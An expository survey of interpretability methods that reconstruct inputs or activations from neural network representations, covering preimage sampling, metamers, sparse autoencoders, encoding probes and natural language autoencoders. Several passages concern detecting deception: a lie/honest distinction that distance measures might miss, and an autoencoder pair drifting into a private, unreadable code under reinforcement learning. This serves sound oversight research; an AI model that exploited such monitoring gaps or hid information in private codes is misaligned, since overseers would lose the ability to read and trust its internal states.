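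The way a decoder fails to recover the input can still reveal something about training. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained decoders that produce many possible images for one activation instead of a single average. They tested these decoders on classifiers of handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated and stretched. For one classifier, which pools its features across the whole image, an averaging decoder produced only a blur. The sampled images showed digits in different places but with the same handwriting and tilt, so the classifier had discarded the position and kept the style.

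Distances between activations may offer something similar for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues found five pairs of prompts with very similar activations among their 100,000, and they suspected that the prompts in each pair overlapped in meaning. This would be evidence of what the model had learned only if the activations for the same prompts were further apart in an untrained copy.

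## Generating the set of inputs that a representation treats alike

Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation, so normally only one text produces a given activation. We learn little about what the model has learned by recovering that text. A stronger approach is to look for inputs that give nearly the same activation. Changing "stir" to "whisk" in the white sauce recipe might hardly move h, while changing "butter" to "gravel" might move it a long way. In this sense, h encodes whatever cannot change without moving h far.

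Huang and colleagues call the set of such inputs the ε-preimage:

B(x) = {x′ ∈ X : d(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the activation that input x produces at a chosen layer and position, d is a measure of distance, ε is a cutoff the researcher sets, and X is the set of valid inputs. The set of inputs treated like x usually contains only x when ε is zero, and it grows to include all of X when ε is large enough. Huang and colleagues justify the cutoff by arguing that later layers can read a large change in the activation more easily than a tiny one.

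### Counting letters

Their clearest case is a small transformer with two layers and one attention head, which they trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. It answered correctly on 99.53% of test strings.

They then trained a decoder to reproduce strings from the model's activations. Such a decoder tends to return the original string, so they added noise to the activation and made the sampling more random. They ran every generated string through the counting model and measured the distance between its activation and the original one, divided by the norm of the original activation. They treated strings within 0.1 as part of the preimage.

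In one example, the model had to count the letter g, which occurred three times. Huang and colleagues first looked at the representation of the g after the bar, in the first layer, between the attention module and the MLP. The strings with nearby representations all asked about g, but some with four g's were closer than one with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were inside the cutoff, so the MLP had made the count more distinct. In the second layer, the model copies information to the colon, where it gives its answer. The preimage there included strings that asked about c, m and other letters, all with a count of three, so the model had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter.

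A probe for the count would not have revealed that the letter was no longer encoded. But the samples could not show whether the model used the count. To test whether it did, Huang and colleagues replaced the attention head's output at each step with its output for a string that differed by one letter. Replacing the output at either step alone had the full effect on the answer, and replacing it at both added almost nothing, as one would expect if the count travels along a single path.

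They did the same for a model that adds three-digit numbers, which was right 98.01% of the time. Some of its activations encoded both tens digits. Others encoded only that the two digits added up to 9, so the samples contained 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 1 and 8. When the tens digits add up to 9, a carry from the ones column can reach the hundreds, as in 245 + 357. The model did not reliably pass that carry along, which accounted for all of its mistakes. Here a decoder led researchers to an explanation of when the model fails, which is much more than they would get from regenerating the input.

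### Larger models and a score

Huang and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and mostly judged the samples by eye. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended the method to models of up to 7 billion parameters and gave it a score. They replace the cutoff with weights, so that an input x counts for more the closer its activation z(x) is to the target activation ẑ:

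P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ)/ε)

The function k falls as the distance grows. If k is 1 up to a distance of ε and 0 beyond it, the result is the ε-preimage again. To draw samples, they fine-tune GPT-2 Small on the kind of text they want to study, freeze it, and train extra layers that feed the activation into it. They add noise to the activations during training to stop the generator from memorising which text goes with which activation. On GPT-2 Small's attention heads, an average of 3.5% of their samples fell outside the cutoff, compared with 10.2% for Huang and colleagues' decoder. For the hardest head, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%.

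The feature consistency rate measures how often a generated text matches the original on a feature the researcher proposes, such as the dish a recipe makes. If 90 of 100 texts generated from the white sauce recipe's activation are also recipes for white sauce, the rate for that activation is 0.9. The final score is the average over many activations. The rate means little without a baseline. In one of Luo, Zhou and Dong's experiments, the feature was which of six equally common translation tasks a prompt contained, so a generator that ignored the activation would still score about 17%.

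In that experiment, Gemma 2 2B received three example translations, such as from English to French, followed by a new word. Before layer 13, the attention outputs consistently encoded neither the task nor the word. From layer 13 to layer 15 they encoded the task, and from layer 16 they encoded the word as well. This helps explain an earlier patching result. If researchers take an activation from one of the middle layers and insert it into a prompt with no examples, the model translates the word in that prompt. If they take it from a later layer, the model gives the translation of the word in the original prompt. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

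Luo, Zhou and Dong also studied how GPT-2 Small supplies the last name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other something, such as a drink. The five attention heads with the highest consistency for the missing name were ones that earlier research had linked to copying or suppressing it. A preimage, like a probe, can also reveal information that the model doesn't need for the task. Another head, for example, encoded neither name clearly but seemed to encode the drink, which doesn't help determine who receives it.

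In a third experiment, their method was better than sparse autoencoders at identifying which attribute of a city or other entity a prompt asked about. The test somewhat favored their method, because each attribute had to correspond to a single autoencoder feature, while the generator had been fine-tuned on prompts of this kind and produced almost nothing else. The method also works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens, and a person still has to propose the features.

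### Faces, noise and which inputs count

Image networks discard more of their input than language models do, so their preimages are larger. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, sample from these preimages with an invertible network. They first train an autoencoder whose code keeps nearly everything about an image. The invertible network then splits this code into the activation under study and a remainder, v, which holds whatever the activation has lost. During training, each coordinate of v comes to follow a standard bell curve. To sample, they keep the activation fixed, draw a random v, run the invertible network backwards and decode the result into a picture. The information in the activation is whatever stays the same across these pictures.

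Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network. In deeper layers, the sampled faces turned in different directions, as they should if the network is to recognise people from any angle. But if the person in the original photograph wore glasses, the sampled faces did too, at every layer, so the pattern was visible without anyone having to suspect it in advance. When the researchers then edited photographs one attribute at a time, FaceNet's output was especially sensitive to glasses and gender. They conclude that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have just put on glasses.

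Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached a much less reassuring result in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks using a search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, which adjusted random noise until its activations at one stage of the network matched those of a natural image or sound. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural examples match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

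People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but those from the last stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy was close to chance. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with networks trained without labels. Other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers either, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Training networks to resist adversarial attacks made their metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images.

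From the late layers of ResNet-50, a standard network, Rombach and colleagues obtained natural pictures, while Feather and colleagues obtained noise. The difference comes from X, the set of inputs that count. Rombach and colleagues deliberately limited X to images that were likely under their training data, which excluded unnatural ones. Feather and colleagues avoided any such restriction because it would hide the mismatch with human perception. When they added a penalty for roughness, people recognised the metamers more often, but still less often than metamers from networks trained to resist attacks. Natural samples are the better guide to how a network will treat ordinary photographs, but someone worried about attackers also needs to know about the noise.

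A network can pass Feather and colleagues' test without being anything like human vision. For example, a network that only copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be perfectly recognisable. Feather and colleagues also could not run the test in reverse, by generating metamers for people, since that would require access to the activity inside a brain. A newer method, *MAME*, explores metamers using people's perceptual responses as feedback.

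### What the decoder adds

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder used what it had learned in training to colour grass and sky, and a good language model can likewise write a convincing recipe using very little information from h. The main objection to reading a representation through a generator is that the generator can supply details itself, and the best evidence for this comes from neuroscience.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Each method translates the scan into features that describe the image and its caption, and a diffusion model then draws a picture from those features. On the dataset where researchers had reported success, the pictures generally captured what the person had seen. On another dataset, designed so that the test images shared no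 categories with the training images, the pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods drew realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older, simpler method worked on both datasets.

One of the original studies generated five pictures per scan and presented the one most like the true image. To test this procedure, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the measurements from each point in the brain across the test images, which should remove all information about what the person saw. Picking the best of five still produced convincing pictures from the shuffled data.

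They traced the problem partly to the dataset. Its images fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the test images closely resembled training images. When they left one group out of the training data, the features predicted for that group's scans shifted towards those of other groups. For many of the groups left out, the translation step never identified the correct group. It acted as a classifier, choosing among categories it had seen in training, and the diffusion model supplied the rest of the image.

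The mathematics of the translation step makes this unsurprising. With a linear translator, the predicted features are always a weighted sum of the training examples' features:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines only the weights m, so if the training features y vary in only a few directions, every prediction will too. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, a more varied training set prevented the collapse even when the number of examples stayed the same. The number of groups needed in the training data grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the data did not have to fill the whole space.

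A common score had helped to hide the failure. It asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the true image than to another image from the test set. Suppose a system can always tell which of k equally common categories an image belongs to, but nothing more. It wins every comparison between categories and half of those within a category, so its score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

This is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40. Shirakawa and colleagues used a harder test, in which the predicted features had to be closer to the true image's features than to those of any of 8,859 training images. For the features that guide the diffusion models, the success rate was nearly 0%.

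They also gave the diffusion models the true features of an image, as if the translation from the brain had been perfect. The pictures matched the originals in meaning but not in appearance, so improving that translation could not have made these methods faithful to what people saw.

### Controls for a language model

Neural network researchers have an advantage over brain researchers because they can run the decoder's output back through the target model. Huang and colleagues do this with every sample and exclude from the preimage any text that gives a very different activation, however plausible the text is.

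This check doesn't catch details that the decoder adds to every sample. Suppose h encodes only "white sauce", but nearly all the sauces in the decoder's training data contain butter. All twenty samples might mention butter and pass the distance check, and a reader would wrongly conclude that h encodes it. A researcher can catch this error by changing "butter" to "oil" in a sample and running it through the target model again. If the activation stays within ε, the butter came from the decoder. Huang and colleagues tested their hypotheses with counterexamples of this kind, which always fell outside the preimage. In one case study, they also enumerated inputs to check that the decoder was not missing whole groups of them.

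The decoder suggests the hypothesis that h encodes butter, but the butter test itself uses only the target model and an edited text. Someone who already suspects that h encodes butter can therefore run the test without a decoder, which is further evidence against the necessity thesis.

Huang and colleagues also compare the probability of each generated token with and without access to the activation h. If "butter" is just as likely without h, its appearance is not evidence about h. The tests from neuroscience also apply here. Giving the decoder an activation from an unrelated text shows how often it would produce the same content anyway, and leaving a topic out of its training data shows whether it can report content it was not trained on. The second test matters most to an overseer who hopes a decoder will reveal unanticipated kinds of deception.

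### Choosing the distance and the cutoff

Huang and colleagues varied ε and chose values that let them read coherent concepts from the samples. This is practical but a little circular, since a researcher who adjusts the cutoff until the samples look coherent is likely to find a coherent concept. Suppose that replacing butter with margarine moves h by 0.03, replacing it with oil moves h by 0.08, and changing the sauce to a pancake moves h by 0.3. Then h seems to encode a sauce made with a solid fat if ε is 0.05, but only a sauce if ε is 0.1.

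Showing how the samples change with distance is safer. Luo, Zhou and Dong did this for one head in GPT-2 Small and found that inputs within a cosine distance of about 0.2 very probably had the same missing name. Cosine distance compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. Comparing with random pairs, as Feather and colleagues did, also helps interpret a distance.

A more serious problem is that these distances treat every direction alike. If h has a length of 100, a cutoff of 0.1 admits any activation within 10 units of it. Suppose the activations for lies and honest answers differ by only 4 units, along a direction that later layers use. The preimage of a lie could then include honest answers, and a person reading the samples would conclude that h doesn't encode lying, even though a linear probe could easily find the difference.

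Luo, Zhou and Dong argue that nearby activations are equivalent for the rest of the network because later layers are continuous functions. Continuity guarantees only that small enough changes have small effects, which doesn't establish that a change of 0.1 is small enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all dimensions equally may not be ideal. A researcher could instead measure distance by the effect on the model's output, but that might miss information the model holds but isn't currently using.

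### Whether people can use what a decoder renders

Samples help only if a person can see what they have in common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test of something close to this. A person sees a target image beside a generative model's image and uses a slider or button for each number in the model's internal code to adjust the second image until it matches the first closely enough.

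In the online experiments, 15 people took part in each condition. With simple shapes, people completed 75% of the puzzles when the controls stood for shape, size, rotation and position, but only 15% with an ordinary autoencoder. With handwritten digits, they completed 38% with an autoencoder and 73% with a model that had a separate control for which digit to draw. The autoencoder reconstructed the digits more accurately, with a mean squared error of 15.5 against 20.8, so a model can evidently be better at regenerating its inputs and still be harder for people to understand.

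Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with one in which people looked at examples and guessed whether one hidden control was set to low, medium or high. On a dataset of wavy lines, people scored 81% on the guessing task with the autoencoder and 65% with a model whose controls had clear meanings. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without working out what the control did. People also sometimes succeeded at the slider task without understanding the controls, by moving one at a time and watching the similarity score. Eight of the ten people in the interview study of digits complained that this score didn't match how similar the images looked to them, so the choice of distance caused problems here too.

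*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) builds image generation into the classifier. The network computes 64 or 256 concept scores from an image and predicts the label from a weighted sum of them. A translator also passes the scores to a pretrained image generator, which has to redraw the input. To see what a concept means, a person multiplies its score, for example by four, and looks at what changes in the redrawn image. For one species of bird, increasing one concept's score made the bird's red eye larger.

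Making the concepts viewable reduced accuracy only slightly. On 200 species of bird, the network's accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 80.6% for the classifier it was built on. Parekh and colleagues also set the most relevant concepts to zero, redrew the image and measured how much the probability of the predicted species fell. The median drop was 0.25, compared with 0.03 when they zeroed the same number of random concepts. This is encouraging, but they had trained the system to redraw images so that they kept the original classifier's label, and giving that goal more weight increased the drop.

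The pictures also contain more than the concepts. The concept scores alone did not reconstruct images well enough, so Parekh and colleagues added a second set of numbers that helps the generator but isn't used for classification. It controls 5 of the generator's 14 inputs, mainly those for the coarsest and finest features of the image. Some concepts changed two things at once, such as a squint and a beard, and the researchers named the concepts themselves by looking at the pictures. They did not study whether people learn more from such pictures than from verbal descriptions, and leave that for future work.

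## Rebuilding an activation from a readable description

Parekh and colleagues' concept scores were readable, but the image generator also needed a second, unreadable set of numbers to redraw the image. Several stricter methods for language models turn an activation into something a person can read, then rebuild the activation from that alone.

Recovering the text x exactly turned out to explain little about a model. The activation h is a better target, because the later layers take it as input. Researchers can also record as many activations as they like, so they can train a decoder without labelling anything.

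The readable description in the middle, which researchers call a bottleneck, is essential because without it a decoder could get a perfect score by copying h. If butter affects h and the description doesn't mention butter, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate. Training therefore favours descriptions that include whatever has a large effect on h, even if nobody thought to ask about it.

The main designs differ in what passes through the middle and what comes out. One of them predicts text instead of rebuilding the activation.

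| Method | What passes through the middle | Where its vocabulary comes from | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active entries of a dictionary | Training, with labels added later | The activation |
| Encoding probe | Named properties of the input | The researcher, beforehand | The activation |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | Ordinary language | The activation |
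| Predictive concept decoder | A few active concepts | Training, with labels added later | The text that follows, or answers about the model |

### A learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder, each of them little more than a matrix. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the usual form:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), and then ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

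The code z has many more entries than h, and σ is a function that usually sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z has the same form as a probe, with its own weights and constant, so the encoder is in effect thousands of probes trained without labels. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. To rebuild h, the decoder multiplies each feature by its entry in z and adds up the results.

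Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant β. Without the second term, the SAE could use the many entries of z to copy the numbers in h almost unchanged, and nobody could read them. The penalty encourages the SAE to use only a few entries at a time.

Suppose an SAE rebuilds the white sauce recipe's activation from three features, with strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and a squared error of 4. If β is 0.5, the loss is 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. A fourth feature with a strength of 1 would lower the error to 3.8 but raise the loss to 3.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.8, so training favours leaving it out. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries, but they also have to leave out features that account for little of h.

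Nobody has to specify the resulting dictionary in advance, but its features come without definitions, so a person or a language model has to label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

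### Whether the dictionary improves on a probe

Kantamneni and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly judged SAEs on measures such as reconstruction error, which may have little to do with understanding. They tested SAEs on the practical task of training probes, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. In one dataset, the probe predicts whether a headline appeared on the front page, and in another, whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

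To build an SAE probe, they encoded the activations, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. An SAE loses some of what is in h, so they expected ordinary probes to perform better when there was plenty of good data. They hoped SAE probes would perform better when data was scarce or poor, because a classifier that can only use meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong.

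They compared two imaginary practitioners. One could choose among five standard methods that use the activation directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The other could also choose SAE probes. For each dataset, both picked the method that did best on a validation set, and the researchers compared their scores on separate test data. This is fairer than trying many SAEs and reporting the one that scored best on the test data.

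With up to 1,024 examples per dataset, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and scored slightly lower on average. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage on average, although the second practitioner sometimes chose them for as many as 40 datasets. SAE probes also didn't help when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. In that test, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because wrong labels would also have spoiled the validation data.

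The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's label, which referred to mentions of living rooms, did not indicate this limitation. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the scores on two shifted datasets by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered them. The main fault therefore seems to be in the features themselves.

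Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added probes that could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

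The SAE was more useful for finding problems nobody was looking for. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Another feature showed that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the researchers discovered this only after finding them with the SAE. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that the SAE made the work much easier, and that their substitute method might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

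Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs rebuild activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity, but they were not significantly better for probing. This is evidence against treating reconstruction as a measure of understanding, though probing is only one measure. The researchers add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe very little.

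Their datasets have since become a standard test. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new way of learning dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares SAE features with probes on the full activation.

Researchers can also use an SAE to change a model's behaviour by editing an entry of z and decoding the result. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on four models by strengthening features for simple topics and checking whether the topics appeared in the text. SAEs did worse than the logit lens, a method that turns an activation directly into scores for tokens. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to mislabelled SAE features. All the activation-editing methods tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines if researchers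 use labelled examples to choose and name the features. However, this gives up much of the advantage of learning a dictionary without labelled examples.

### Predicting the activation from named features

An encoding probe reverses ordinary probing by predicting activations from properties that already have names, which avoids the labelling problem. In *Beyond Decodability*, Gaofei Shen and colleagues list such properties for each word or slice of sound, then predict the activation from the list using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

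They wanted to know how much each property contributes to h, which ordinary probes can't tell them. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. It would be wrong to conclude that the activations are mainly about the speaker, because the two tasks have different numbers of possible answers and may differ in difficulty. An encoding probe puts all the properties on one scale, the variance they leave unexplained:

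UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations) = 1 − R²

The researchers then leave out one group of properties, fit the regression again and see how far UV rises. This also helps with properties that tend to occur together. Suppose UV is 40% with the full list. If it stays at 40% without grammatical categories but rises to 55% without the words, the categories add nothing the words don't already provide, however well an ordinary probe can predict them.

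In the basic wav2vec2 and a version trained to transcribe speech, acoustic properties and speech sounds each contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity, even though the speaker was easy to decode. In the last few layers of a version trained to identify speakers, however, the full list explained most of the variance, and removing the speaker's identity from the list left almost all of the variance unexplained. Removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference, although an ordinary probe could still decode them from those layers with some success.

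Words contributed more than grammar in every model the researchers discuss in detail, including the text model BERT. But grammar always added something beyond the words, so earlier probes that seemed to find grammar were probably not just recognising words.

The size of these contributions depends partly on how many numbers the researchers use to describe each property. They used 100 for each word but only 25 for its acoustics. When they compressed the word descriptions to 25 numbers, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties.

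A property's share of the variance also doesn't measure its importance to the model. In the earlier example, lies and honest answers were 4 units apart in an activation of length 100, so the difference would probably account for far less than 1% of the variance. An encoding probe would rank it near the bottom, though it might determine what the model says next. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds associations, not causes.

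As with an ordinary probe, the researcher has to choose the properties beforehand. But an encoding probe shows how much of h those properties fail to predict, which even a large set of ordinary probes would not. Some of the unpredicted part may come from properties missing from the list, and some from listed properties that affect h in ways a linear regression can't capture.

### A description in words

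A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text, then rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy, and receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, h. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace its vector with h, rescaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. For the white sauce recipe, one of them might read "Recipe instructions for a butter and flour base, next step likely to involve simmering".

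The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from, typically about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt but never sees the recipe or h. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a model that has read a description is in a different state from one that has read the recipe. A final linear step, learned in training, converts the reconstructor's activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.

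An SAE can only combine features from its dictionary, while an NLA can in principle express anything that fits into about 500 tokens, and nobody has to label its output. However, the SAE's encoder is a simple calculation on h, while the NLA's verbalizer is an entire language model, which can add its own inferences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

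FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the average squared distance between an activation and h̄ is 0.50, and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15. Then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstructions would score 1, always guessing h̄ would score 0, and reconstructions worse than that guess would score below 0.

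Comparison with the average is important because activations often point in similar directions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that when all the vectors have the same length, the squared error depends only on the cosine of the angle between h and ĥ. For vectors of length 1,

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

A reconstruction can have a high cosine but a low FVE if the activations are bunched together. An error of 0.15 corresponds to a cosine of 0.925, but if the activations' average squared distance from h̄ were only 0.20, the FVE would be just 0.25.

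### Training the two halves

At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because the model it was copied from has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation of the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the analysis. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

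Claude's instructions for these analyses are to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ends. Claude sees only the text, so its answers are guesses about the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases. Some of Claude's style persists in the finished verbalizer, which still writes short paragraphs with topic headings.

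After the warm start, the two halves train together on new activations, without further analyses from Claude. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It reads a description, predicts h and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error.

The verbalizer needs a different method because its output consists of separate words. Nobody can adjust "butter" by a tiny amount and see how the error changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions and receives a reward for each:

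r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

If four descriptions of the recipe's activation lead to errors of 0.20, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, the average error is 0.20. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the second and less likely to write ones like the third. In practice the researchers apply a logarithm to the reward, though they found informally that leaving it out gives better writing at the same FVE.

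This reward doesn't require readable text, so the two models could settle on a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers did drift into garbled text while FVE went up. The researchers therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The warm start and this penalty together kept the text readable, though its quality still declined steadily during training. The reward also doesn't require the text to be true, and the text makes some false claims about the input.

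FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. In the example above, where the average squared distance from h̄ was 0.50, the average error would fall from 0.30–0.35 after the warm start to 0.10–0.20 at the end. But a large improvement in FVE may add little useful information. On one set of classification questions, answers based on descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations were correct 83% of the time early in training and 86% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the layer may not hold the missing information, the test may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words.

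The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. More researchers could run a smaller version, such as the one in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which follows the same recipe on Qwen3 8B with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Using a finished NLA is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. A probe needs only a single multiplication and sum, so it can run on every token a model processes.

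Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer only recognises whole activations like those it saw in training. They used four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, with target models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave the verbalizers vectors that no single text had produced, such as the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". The descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the added word's own activation never led to the expected word, the combined vector did so 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizers evidently respond to directions within an activation, at least for simple words and relations.

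### Chalnev's version, and a comparison with probes

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. It also trains one model to describe activations from Qwen3 8B and another to rebuild them, with a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning and a penalty to keep the text coherent. In the warm start, the describing model learns to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens, instead of using summaries by Claude. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals.

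The descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. When Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions and compared each one with 1,000 candidates, the closest match was the original 95.7% of the time. But many descriptions kept the situation and changed the details. In one, Alice giving away apples became Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev says the retrieval test mostly confirms that the two models work together, not that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this result the earliest evidence that such training can produce text that identifies an activation without describing it.

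Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 answered each question from the description, while the probes used the activation directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the activation at the last token.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| What is the gender of the person in the biography? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
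| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Is the language identified correctly? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probes scored higher than the descriptions in every comparison. Including other languages in the training text raised the last description score to 78.5%, still well below the probe's score. The descriptions also omitted information in arithmetic. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe always found the answer's first digit in the activation, but only 52% of the descriptions included it.

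The comparison favours the probes in one way, because each probe had labelled examples of its question, while the describing model was not given the questions. GPT-5 may also have caused some of the errors. The experiment was interim and much smaller than Anthropic's, with descriptions of at most 128 tokens. Still, the arithmetic test shows that a description can omit information that is easy to read from the activation. Chalnev concludes that someone who already has a question should train a probe.

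### Predicting behaviour instead of the activation

All these methods count an error in h as equally serious whether or not it affects the model's output. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, change the target. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who wrote *InversionView*.) Their encoder turns an activation into a short list of concepts, much as an SAE does:

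h′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc h + b)

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts them back into a vector, h′. The decoder, a modified copy of the target model, receives h′ and has to predict text rather than match h′ to h.

For training, Huang, Choi and colleagues cut web pages into passages of 48 tokens and split each into three equal parts. Llama 3.1 8B processes the first two parts, and the encoder selects 16 of its 32,768 concepts for each token in the middle part. The decoder receives only those concepts and must predict the third part, token by token. For example, it might have to predict "then slowly add the milk" from concepts that were active during "stir in the flour". The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user. The encoder is not given the question, so its concepts have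 to be useful for many questions.

The decoder is trained to predict the real continuation of the web page, not what Llama would have written. Huang, Choi and colleagues also tried training it to match Llama's own predictions, which worked slightly less well. A decoder trained on real continuations may therefore learn mainly what the text is about, and less about anything peculiar to Llama.

Its concepts were about as easy to interpret as an SAE's features. They scored higher with less than 36 million tokens of training, but with more, SAEs that could use 50 features at a time overtook them. The researchers also trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, and these stopped improving early too. Predicting behaviour may take fewer concepts than rebuilding h, but it also seems to give the encoder less to learn from.

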